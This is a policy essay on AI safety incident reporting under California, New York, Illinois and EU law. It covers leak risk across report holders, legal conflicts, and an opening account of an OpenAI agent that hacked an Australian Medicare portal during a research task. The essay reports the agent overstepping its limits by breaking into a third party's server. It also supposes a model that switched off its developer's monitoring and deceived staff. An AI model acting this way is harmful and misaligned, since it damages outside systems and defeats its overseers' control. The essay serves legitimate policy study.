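On June 18, 2026, US time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions without an account or password, and it read parts of internal program files. OpenAI's security team had logged the incident by August 12, during a review of old test and training runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.

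The event almost certainly did not meet the states' definition of a critical safety incident. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Nobody was hurt, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor". The only remaining trigger is deception, but the agent got around Services Australia's blocks, not OpenAI's.

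KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason California's law might not apply, saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation in which the Hugging Face attack began. The exclusion is narrower than that and would not cover a task about medical spending, because the task was not designed to elicit deception. Even if the agent had hidden its actions from OpenAI, the company could still have disputed whether those actions showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

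California therefore had no mandatory report to pass on. Even with one, it is unclear whether Cal OES could have sent it to Australia. Cal OES could have sent the report to a federal agency, which might have warned the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's digital intelligence agency. Cal OES might also have phoned Services Australia directly, since just a warning to check a server is arguably not a "report" under the sharing clause. The simplest option would have been to ask OpenAI to tell Australia, but Cal OES could not have ordered OpenAI to do so.

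The events after September 10 show how little the number of recipients can matter. Services Australia found the email about 36 hours after it arrived. On September 15, the agency's staff and its penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking a system, confirmed the vulnerability. They told the Australian Signals Directorate at 5:26 p.m. and took the portal offline at 6. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard only on September 19, four days after Services Australia, which had the technical staff and controlled the server, had shut the portal. A ministerial aide suggested notifying the Institute because "we will get asked when they were advised".

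Having more recipients brought some benefit. The Signals Directorate asked OpenAI what the model had done and helped arrange a call with its security team in San Francisco. The AI Safety Institute might have contributed more if the problem had been the model's behavior rather than a weak server.

Publicity may have led to more change than official channels did. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained publicly about the delay and said investigators would ask why government systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized and agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He said OpenAI would now notify affected organizations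 before it fully understood an incident. It had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). The detailed timeline became public because a senator asked for the government's emails and a minister tabled almost 100 pages of them. Under California's rules, the public would have seen only an anonymized entry in an annual account.

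### What a broader definition would have changed

California may widen its definition. Chen (2026) reported on August 22, in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, that OpenAI had asked the state to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards". The proposal covered models that bypass a third party's security controls, which describes the Medicare incident well. OpenAI's security team had already logged that incident, but the company had not yet told Australia.

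In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). California published its recommendations for AI safety legislation on November 18 (Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026)). The wider definition in the FRONTIER Act as introduced would probably have covered the Medicare incident too, though the same doubt about "loss of control" applies to it as to the Hugging Face attack.

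If OpenAI discovered the incident on August 12, California's 15-day rule with a broader definition would have required a report by August 27, two weeks before the email to Services Australia. A 72-hour rule would have required one by August 15. Neither rule would have shortened the 54 days between the breach and OpenAI's record of it, because both deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident. Kwon told the October hearing that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, which would shorten that delay.

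Earlier reporting to Cal OES would have helped Australia only if somebody there had recognized the risk and passed on a warning. The workload could make that less likely. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Some of those notices may concern the same incident, but if half had led to separate reports, Cal OES's two proposed staff would have had about 50 to read from OpenAI alone.

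A broader definition would therefore work better alongside a duty to notify the affected system's owner at the same time as the state. Services Australia could then have started work on its server in August without waiting for Cal OES, a federal intermediary or a foreign-sharing arrangement. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory breach reporting (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026), and the Australian government is considering requiring it.

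## Whether each additional recipient raises the risk of a leak

Every authority that stores a copy of a confidential report gives thieves another place to steal it from. This added risk matters less for incident reports, because leaking one would usually do far less harm than leaking a Model Report.

### What a thief could learn

The state incident forms have four fields, and a developer could fill them in truthfully without explaining how to repeat the failure. But these reports are sensitive despite being short, because New York and Illinois require them within 72 hours, when the developer may not have fixed the weakness. One sentence about how a model got around its monitoring could help an attacker that week and be almost useless a month later.

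An internal-use summary may stay sensitive for longer, because it can describe an unreleased model's capabilities. Competitors would want that information, as would a foreign intelligence service deciding which company's weights to steal.

A European Model Report contains much more, including an account of the developer's safeguards and sample inputs and outputs from its tests. A criminal could look for the weakest safeguard, and a rival could study the developer's methods. If testers got the model to help with a biological weapon, the samples might include some of that help. European incident files start shorter but grow as the developer adds updates and a final report.

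Stock traders are another possible audience, because an unpublished report of a serious incident at a listed company such as Alphabet or Meta could move its share price.

### One, three and ten holders

Suppose that *n* organizations each hold a copy of a report, and that each has the same probability *p* of a breach in a given year. One holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*. If breaches are independent, all of the holders do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one breach is

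1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With an illustrative *p* of 2 percent, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 2 percent for one holder, 5.9 percent for three and 18.3 percent for ten. The chance also grows with time. If three holders keep the report for five years, it reaches 26 percent, which is a good reason to delete old copies.

The developer also holds the report. If its own risk of a leak were 10 percent a year, filing the report with one office that had a 2 percent yearly risk would raise the total only to 11.8 percent.

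The formula also gives a rough estimate of the risk added by New York's copy rule, which makes the DFS office a second government holder of a federal incident report. If each holder has a 2 percent chance of a breach, the chance of at least one government breach rises from 2 percent to just under 4. That increase seems acceptable to keep the state informed, given how short the reports are, but it would be harder to justify for a full Model Report.

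In practice, the probability of a leak, *p*, varies between offices. Adding one office with a 10 percent risk raises the overall risk about as much as adding five with a 2 percent risk each. An attacker who knows which offices have the report can also target the least secure one.

Breaches are not independent either, because offices often buy the same software. Suppose three holders used one file-storage product, and attackers could reach the report only through a flaw in it. If attackers exploited such a flaw in 2 percent of years, the annual chance of a leak would be 2 percent, not 5.9 percent. That is better for a single report, because a thief gains little from a second copy. But the same flaw might expose every developer's reports at all three offices, and an attacker could combine documents that no single office held. A widely used product also attracts more attackers, so *p* may be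 higher.

### Files that regulators have lost

In 2016, hackers exploited a software defect in EDGAR, the system through which companies file documents with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They took test files, which companies can submit to check that EDGAR will process the real ones. Some of the test files contained unpublished earnings. The SEC (2019) alleged that traders used the information before at least 157 earnings releases and made at least $4.1 million. Three of the nine defendants later settled, according to the SEC's *Three Traders Settle Fraud Charges in Edgar Hacking Case* (2020).

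The SEC's technical staff repaired the defect when they found it, but the agency's chairman, Jay Clayton, learned of the intrusion only in August 2017 and told the public that September. In *Testimony on "Oversight of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission"*, Clayton (2017) said the SEC believed the hackers had not reached personal data. Staff later found two people's Social Security numbers in a test file that the hackers had opened, according to The Hedge Fund Journal's *SEC Chairman Comments on Cyber Intrusion Review*.

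The companies had put secrets in files that did not need them. An AI developer takes a similar risk if it adds technical detail that an incident form does not require, although an expert may need that detail to make use of the report.

A cyberattack on the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in 2020 exposed documents on two COVID-19 vaccines. BioNTech's *Statement Regarding Cyber Attack on European Medicines Agency* (2020) disclosed on December 9 that intruders had opened documents from the company's vaccine application with Pfizer. The documents were on an EMA server, and nobody had broken into either company's own systems. Mezher's *Cyberattack* (2021) reports that the intruders also reached documents on Moderna's vaccine. EMA traced the breach to a single IT application.

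In January 2021 EMA confirmed that some of the stolen documents were online. It found that individual emails were authentic, but that the perpetrators had combined messages from different users and added titles in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. Someone could alter a stolen AI report in the same way, and the developer might be unable to correct the record without publishing the confidential original.

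The closest parallel to AI safety reports is the set of files on chemical plants in the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a system run by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. An intruder had access to the system from January 23 to 26, 2024, having put a web shell, a hidden program for running commands remotely, on an Ivanti network device. The system held the plants' vulnerability self-assessments and security plans, including details of alarms and cybersecurity controls, as well as personal data on 506,191 people.

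CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* reports no evidence that the intruder copied any data. But in a notice attached to a letter by Senator Charles Grassley (2025), the Department of Homeland Security admits that CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence", because the old system gave investigators limited visibility.

Flaws in Ivanti software exposed a second CISA system at the same time, which shows how shared software can break the independence assumption. On January 19, four days before the intrusion began, CISA had ordered federal agencies to deal with such flaws, and it says it complied rapidly itself. The chemical program had stopped operating after its legal authority lapsed in July 2023, but CISA was still storing its files.

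### Newer breaches, in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, Microsoft warned the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, about unusual activity in the OCC's email system. An intruder had used one account with administrative privileges to read staff mailboxes. The OCC (2025) told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information on banks' financial condition. The Paypers' *Banks restrict data transfers to OCC amid cybersecurity concerns* adds that the intrusion lasted more than a year and exposed cybersecurity assessments.

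The OCC has a separate system for transferring large files, but this information was in email. Cal OES's confidential portal likewise would not protect a summary that an analyst attached to a message.

JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Bank of New York Mellon reportedly paused some electronic sharing with the OCC afterward (Sagalow, 2025, S&P Global). After a breach, AI developers would still have to file their required reports, but they could easily stop volunteering additional information.

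Canada found a breach of its export-permit system on November 25, 2026, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Canada Says Export Permit Breach Affected 125,000 Documents* reports that it affected about 125,000 documents and 4,600 people or organizations. Most of the permits concern military goods. Engadget's *Hackers breached a Canadian government permit system* says the hackers obtained the files, but the government had not confirmed that anyone copied them. Canadian officials said that intruders on government networks appeared to be using AI-enabled tools, and that organizations around the world had detected similar incidents. If the same tools work against many governments at once, it is even harder to defend the assumption that each recipient's risk of a breach is independent of the others'.

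The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, disclosed a breach on November 24 (ABC News, *Treasury's FinCEN says 'cybersecurity incident' includes 'unauthorized access' of some systems*, 2026). It took some systems offline and moved certain filing deadlines to December 30, according to IBTimes UK's *US Treasury's FinCEN Investigates Unauthorised Access to Some Systems* (2026). The incident-reporting sections of California's and New York's AI laws do not provide for such an outage, so a developer facing a 72-hour deadline would need another secure way to file.

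| Breach | Files the intruder could reach | Was anything taken? | When companies heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, 2016 | Test filings, some with unpublished earnings | Yes | Public statement in September 2017 |
| EMA, 2020 | COVID-19 vaccine and medicine documents | Yes; some appeared online | BioNTech heard on December 9, 2020 |
| CISA, January 2024 | Chemical plants' security plans and staff data | Unknown | Formal letters on June 20, 2024 |
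| OCC, found February 2025 | Emails about banks' finances and supervision | Intruder read emails | Public notice after two weeks; letter to banks after two months |
| Canada, found November 2026 | Export-permit documents | Not confirmed | Within six days of discovery |

These cases are not enough to estimate *p*, because a list of breaches leaves out every regulator that kept its files safe. But they show that *p* is above zero even at an agency that specializes in cybersecurity. Clayton (2019) conceded in *Statement on EDGAR Hacking Enforcement Action* that no system can be entirely safe from intrusion.

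### A need to know and an authorization to know

California limits which staff may read internal-use summaries more strictly than New York does. The text that Counsel Stack reproduces requires Cal OES to take "all necessary precautions" to restrict the summaries to personnel with a "specific need to know". The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires "all reasonable precautions" and limits access to "personnel authorized to know".

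A specific need to know depends on the reader's task, so a Cal OES analyst studying one developer's models would normally have no reason to open another developer's summary. Authorization can depend only on the person, so the DFS office could clear ten employees once and let them all read every summary. An attacker who took over any one of those ten accounts could then read every summary too. The DFS office also has more room to decide that a safeguard costs too much under a "reasonable" standard than under a "necessary" one. It could still adopt California's stricter test as its own policy.

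The legislatures wrote these limits for the summaries, but both provisions cover "any reports related to internal use", and developers state on the incident form whether internal use was involved. If it was, a developer could argue that the limits also cover its incident report. This argument is doubtful because the limits appear alongside the duty to receive summaries, but either office could easily apply them to incident reports too.

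Neither provision specifies encryption, access logs or a date for deleting files.

### Sharing less and keeping better records

The simplest remedy is to send a summary instead of the full file. Suppose the AI Office holds a complete Model Report and gives two national authorities only the pages on bias. If all three have the same 2 percent risk of a leak, the chance that some part leaks is still 5.9 percent, but the chance that the whole report leaks stays at 2 percent. But the national authorities cannot check what the AI Office left out.

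Alternatively, the AI Office could let an outside official read the report on the AI Office's system without downloading it. This avoids creating another stored copy, but an attacker who took over the official's account could read whatever the official could, and a reader could still photograph the screen or take notes. View-only access would suit the parts of a Model Report that few people need, such as the account of how a developer protects its weights. A state office could share an internal-use summary the same way.

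Encryption protects files from an intruder only if the keys are stored elsewhere. CISA had encrypted the chemical plants' files but found copies of the keys in the same environment, though it believes the intruder could not have seen them. An office holding AI reports could avoid that doubt by keeping the keys on a separate system.

Access logs would show who opened which report and when. The OCC (2025) could tell banks that it had identified the compromised mailboxes, the dates and the messages involved. CISA, however, could not determine whether anyone had opened the chemical files. Logs don't stop an intruder, and they give early warning only if somebody reviews them.

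Finally, a legislature could require an office to tell developers promptly about a breach. A developer that knew thieves had a description of its monitoring could change the monitoring before they used the description. The formal notice from CISA (2024) reached chemical plants almost five months after the intrusion, which would be too late for a weakness in a model already in use.

The reporting provisions in California and New York contain no duty to warn the developer of a leak. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity but has no express duty to warn the developer. California's general breach law requires state agencies to notify residents when someone takes certain unencrypted personal information, but a description of a model's weaknesses is not personal information.

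New York could reasonably give the DFS office 72 hours to report a breach after discovering it, the same time it gives developers to report an incident. The duty would also have to cover copies held elsewhere. If a federal agency lost a report that the DFS office had sent it, the agency should have to warn both the DFS office and the developer.

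## Conflicting legal claims on a shared report

A report can harm its developer even if it never leaks. An authority that lawfully receives a copy may use it to enforce its own law, and people suing the developer may demand a copy. One government may also order the developer to hand over technical information that another government forbids it to disclose.

### From incident report to evidence

Suppose a developer tells the DFS office in March 2027 that a model it sells in Europe switched off part of the company's monitoring for two days. To explain on the form why the event qualifies, the developer writes that the model deceived its staff in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. That statement is a written admission of something several other people might want to prove.

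New York's Attorney General could use the admission against the company if it had publicly called its monitoring reliable. If the DFS office sent the report to the European Commission, as a broad reading of New York's law allows, the Commission could use it to show that the company's Model Report had overstated its safeguards. The Commission can fine a model developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Shareholders who claimed that the company had misled them could offer the same admission as evidence in federal court.

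The states' reporting rules don't limit how a report can be used. The public-records exemption in *California SB 53* (2025) does not stop anyone from using a report in court, and neither does New York's. The Illinois Act gives private citizens no right to sue under it, but it also does not "limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Somebody injured by a model could therefore bring an ordinary negligence claim and try to use the incident report to support it.

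EU law limits what the AI Office may do with information about AI systems, but it has no equally clear rule for information about models. A 1992 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice suggests how the Court might fill the gap. Spanish authorities wanted to use banks' answers to the Commission in a national competition case. The Court held that they could not use the answers as evidence but could open their own investigation because of them, since they did not have to suffer "acute amnesia". On that approach, a Spanish privacy regulator that saw part of a Model Report could investigate but would have to gather its own evidence. The judgment is a weaker guide for AI models, because the competition rules expressly limited how the information could be used.

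The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds a limit that applies only to a developer facing a fine and its advisers, not to the Commission. The developer may see the Commission's file, which could include documents from its competitors, but may use them only in that case or in related proceedings under the AI Act.

| Law | Limit on use | Protection in court |
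|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois AI laws | None in the reporting rules | None in the reporting rules |
| EU AI Act, AI systems | AI Act purposes, for information the AI Office collects with its new powers | No express bar |
| EU AI Act, models | No express limit, but a duty to delete data no longer needed | No express bar |
| EU rules on access to the file | The case in question and related AI Act proceedings | Applies to those who get access |
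| US cyber-incident law of 2022 | Listed purposes, with a partial ban on regulatory use | Report barred from evidence and discovery |

### What Congress did for cyber incidents

The 2022 cyber-incident law shows how much protection a legislature can give. Under the U.S. Code, federal agencies may use a company's report to CISA only for listed purposes, such as stopping a cyber threat or prosecuting a related crime. Federal and state governments may not regulate the company using information obtained solely from the report. Courts may not admit the report as evidence, and filing it doesn't waive legal privilege. These protections also cover drafts written only to prepare the report, but not the company's ordinary server logs, so an opponent could still use the logs to prove the same facts.

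A company can lose some of this protection if it ignores CISA's questions until the agency issues a subpoena, because CISA may then give the answers to prosecutors or regulators for enforcement. The ban on regulatory use also has an exception for governments that let companies meet those governments' reporting requirements by filing with CISA. A deference clause does almost exactly that, so if Cal OES designated CISA's rule, which is unlikely, California could probably use the reports for enforcement.

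Copying the whole scheme into an AI law would go too far, because California's Attorney General could no longer use an incident report to prove that a developer had lied to the public about catastrophic risk. A better version would keep reports out of private lawsuits but let authorities use them to enforce the AI law.

An older law on critical infrastructure requires state and local governments to get a company's written consent before passing on information the company submitted to the federal government. The law covers only voluntary submissions, so compulsory AI reports would not qualify. But Congress could attach similar conditions to a federal AI report, and a state attorney general who received a copy would have to observe them.

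### Self-incrimination and legal privilege

A company can't refuse to file a report in the United States on the ground that the report would incriminate it, because the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination doesn't cover corporations. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an employee who keeps company records must produce them even if they incriminate the employee. An engineer may still refuse to answer a prosecutor's questions about their own conduct.

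Sharing an engineer's answers can damage a prosecution if a foreign authority compelled them. In 2017 a federal appeals court in New York overturned the convictions of two former bank traders because a key witness had read testimony that British regulators had compelled the traders to give. An American prosecutor might therefore prefer not to see a European authority's interview notes.

EU law gives companies slightly more protection. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may require a company to answer factual questions and supply documents, but may not force it to admit an infringement. *Orkem* was a competition case, but the Court would probably apply the same principle to requests under the AI Act. The Commission would then be able to ask when a developer's security team first logged an incident, but not to demand that the developer explain why it broke the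 law by reporting late.

American and EU law also differ on which lawyers' communications are privileged. American law would normally protect a memo by an in-house lawyer in San Francisco on whether an incident is reportable. In EU competition investigations, privilege covers only communications with independent lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* (2010). If the same rule applied under the AI Act, the Commission could demand the memo. If the developer handed it over, plaintiffs in California would argue that the company had waived privilege.

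The developer would have a good argument that the memo is still privileged if the Commission had compelled disclosure over its objection. It would probably lose if it had volunteered the memo, because most federal appeals courts do not let a company waive privilege for a regulator and keep it against everyone else. Developers can avoid much of this problem by keeping legal advice out of their reports. The underlying facts are not privileged in any case.

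### What plaintiffs can demand

In American civil discovery, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents before trial. A plaintiff would usually not need to ask Cal OES for an incident report, because the developer has a copy. The court could order the parties to keep the report secret, but the plaintiff's lawyers would still read it.

Discovery can also reach reports filed in Brussels. Article 78 of the AI Act does not give developers a privilege in foreign courts. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that American courts may order a party to produce evidence even when a foreign law prohibits disclosure, after weighing the interests of both countries.

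Trial courts have reached different results when plaintiffs sought companies' submissions to the Commission in cartel cases. In 2002, a court in Washington ordered companies to produce them in litigation over vitamin prices. In 2007, a court in northern California refused to order production in a case about rubber chemicals, partly because the Commission objected that disclosure would harm its leniency program. The Commission could raise a similar objection to disclosing AI reports, but it would be less persuasive for a compulsory report than for a voluntary confession.

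A complainant in a European case can also seek documents through US discovery. After the chipmaker AMD complained to the Commission about Intel, it asked a federal court in California to order Intel to produce documents. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that the court had the power to do so but did not have to. The Commission had said it did not want the help, and the trial court eventually refused AMD's request. A company that builds products on an AI model may complain to the Commission about the model's developer, so it could try the same approach.

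### When Brussels asks for what Washington restricts

Under the European Commission's July regulation, the AI Office can now require access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and can give evaluators as much access as the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

American export controls could be such a constraint. They can require a license before anyone sends certain technical information abroad. Showing that information to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, so flying AI Office experts to San Francisco would not avoid the problem. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but four months later it announced that it would rescind it. Other controls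 could still cover parts of a Model Report, such as a test result in which the model described how to produce a chemical weapon.

The July regulation also lets the Commission require a developer to disable logs that track its access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation. Export rules require companies to keep records of their exports for five years. A developer could probably meet both requirements by recording what it had made available but not what the evaluators did, though it would need to agree on this in advance. If it had to wait for an export license, it could ask the Commission to extend the deadline, but the Commission may refuse if delay would harm its investigation.

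The developer has less room to negotiate over classified information. If US government scientists tested a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons and classified the results, an employee who sent them to the AI Office could be committing a crime. The Code of Practice has a national-security exception for Model Reports, but Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, on information requests and model evaluations, contain no such exception. It would be sensible for the developer to tell the AI Office that it is withholding classified results and refer the office to the US government. The US and the EU have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2007.

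In June 2026 a US order suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's most advanced models, and Anthropic responded by disabling the models for all users, according to tportal's *Von der Leyen*, a Croatian news report. A conflict with the AI Act is less likely when nobody in Europe can use a model. The conflict would be much sharper if the US government let European customers use a model but stopped European regulators from examining it.

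### American objections and the European position

The US government has objected to foreign regulation of American technology companies since early 2025. In Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on these companies. Ten days later, President Trump directed officials in a memorandum to consider tariffs in response to foreign fines and regulations that burden American companies. In August 2025, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission warned large technology companies that weakening Americans' privacy or data security to satisfy a foreign government could violate American law. A developer might cite that warning if the AI Office demanded an incident file containing American users' conversations.

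By September 2026 the objections extended to voluntary testing by an ally. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The official also said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic declined twice within a month to submit a model.

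These reports describe a White House request for delay, not a legal ban. The request was enough in London because the institute relies on companies' cooperation. It would be a poor defense before the European Commission, which can compel access, because such a request does not release a developer from its duties. If the request became a binding order, a developer might have to choose between breaking American law, paying a European fine and withdrawing the model from the EU market.

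The Commission was in much the same position as the British institute until it gained its enforcement powers in August. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about an earlier Mythos model without getting access, while OpenAI had offered access to one of its models. A spokesperson, asked how the Commission would keep such access secure, promised the necessary precautions but gave no details. An American official worried about theft could reasonably want more detail.

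European leaders have tried to avoid a confrontation. After the June order, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen praised American steps to make companies release powerful models responsibly. She said it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to use the best models safely, and proposed aviation safety as an example of cooperation. The Commission has still continued to question American developers. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recorded, where these had affected the EU, and what they had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). There is no public sign that Washington told either company not to answer.

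### Can a state make its own arrangement with Brussels?

The US Constitution forbids states from making treaties. Under the Compact Clause, a state also needs the consent of Congress for any "Agreement or Compact" with another state or a foreign power. Read literally, the clause would stop the DFS office from signing even a confidentiality arrangement with the Commission without that consent.

Courts have read the clause more loosely. In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), the Supreme Court indicated that states need consent only for agreements that could increase their political power at the expense of federal supremacy. It used that test in *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978) to uphold a tax compact that Congress had never approved. Both cases concerned agreements between states. *Holmes v. Jennison* (1840) concerned Vermont's attempt to surrender a fugitive to Canada. Chief Justice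 Taney thought the clause prohibited even informal understandings with foreign governments, but the justices divided evenly.

The closest modern case favors the states. In 2019 the Trump administration sued California for linking its carbon market to Quebec's. A federal trial judge rejected the Treaty and Compact Clause claims in March 2020 and the foreign affairs claim in July. The federal government appealed but dropped the case after President Biden took office, so no higher court reviewed the decision. A non-binding promise to keep documents secret is much more modest than a shared carbon market.

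States already make such promises. California's privacy agency signed declarations of cooperation with its French counterpart in 2024 and its British counterpart in 2025. Several state insurance departments have joined an international memorandum under which supervisors exchange confidential information. These are good precedents for the DFS office, which supervises foreign banks and insurers, but somewhat weaker ones for Cal OES.

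Foreign-affairs preemption is the greater danger. Under this doctrine, courts can set aside state action that interferes with national foreign policy. The Supreme Court used it in *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) against an Oregon inheritance law that led judges to criticize communist governments. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Second World War. It found that the law interfered with the president's policy of settling Holocaust-era claims through agreements with European governments. If Washington and Brussels agreed on how to exchange AI safety files, a separate New York arrangement could fail for a similar reason.

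A White House request to two companies is a much weaker basis for preemption. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court held that a presidential memorandum could not by itself make Texas courts follow an international judgment. The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force could still sue, and a cautious state office might decide that one European file is not worth a lawsuit.

The DFS office could avoid most of the Compact Clause problem by sending a report without signing anything, but the foreign-affairs risk would remain. If the report contains controlled technical information, the office could also need a license before emailing it to Brussels, because American export rules apply to government bodies as well as companies.

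### Caution and inconsistent stories

Developers have good reasons to resist automatic sharing. A report written within 72 hours may contain guesses that turn out to be wrong, and an opponent could quote them years later. In its comments on a draft of the EU's July regulation, CCIA Europe (2026), the European arm of the trade group CCIA, called the protection of business secrets "disproportionately weak". It criticized the Commission's broad discretion over redactions and asked for a need-to-know rule and more time to object.

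The final regulation partly answers these concerns. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted file, and they may not show it to the developer that hired them. In exceptional cases the Commission may withhold a document even from them. But companies have only one week to object when the Commission proposes to disclose something they consider confidential. A company that volunteers a document is also treated as having agreed to the accused developer getting access to it under these rules. A developer might therefore reasonably leave out helpful detail about a competitor's model or an attack on several companies.

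Regulators can reply that if authorities don't share information with each other, a company can give each of them a different account. In its November questions, for example, the Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, and without other records it would struggle to check the answers. Mondaq notes that the Commission can fine a developer for incorrect or misleading information, but someone first has to discover that the information is wrong.

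Because the laws differ, a developer might correctly report three incidents to the EU and none to California. This is a reason to read the reports alongside the legal definitions and to let developers explain an apparent contradiction before anyone accuses them of lying, but it isn't a strong reason to prohibit comparing the reports.

### Waivers, use limits and notice

Company waivers work well when a developer wants two authorities to cooperate, for example in tracing stolen weights. As in cartel cases, they help little when a company has something to hide. A waiver also can't remove export controls or declassify a test result, because only the US government can lift those restrictions.

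Use-limitation clauses deal more directly with developers' fear that a safety report will become evidence in an unrelated case. A clause in a confidentiality arrangement could restrict the authority that received the report, but it would not bind a shareholder who sought the developer's copy. Only Congress could reliably block that request, as it did for cyber incidents. A state statute would not be enough, because federal courts apply their own privilege rules to claims under federal law. Any limit should have an exception for false statements to an authority, or it would protect the inconsistencies that sharing can expose.

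Notifying the developer before a transfer is the easiest remedy to adopt, because a state office could start doing it without new legislation. If the DFS office told a developer it planned to send a report to Brussels, the developer could point out classified passages, export-controlled details or an early guess that it had since corrected. Illinois will require each large developer to name a contact for government inquiries, so the state's offices will know whom to notify.

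The main drawback is delay, because the July regulation allows a week for objections and can then add at least another week before disclosure. Two weeks would be far too long if thieves were copying a model's weights. An office should be able to send an urgent warning immediately and notify the developer afterward. It should also be able to postpone notice when it suspects that a developer has misled another authority, because advance notice would give the developer time to make its stories match.
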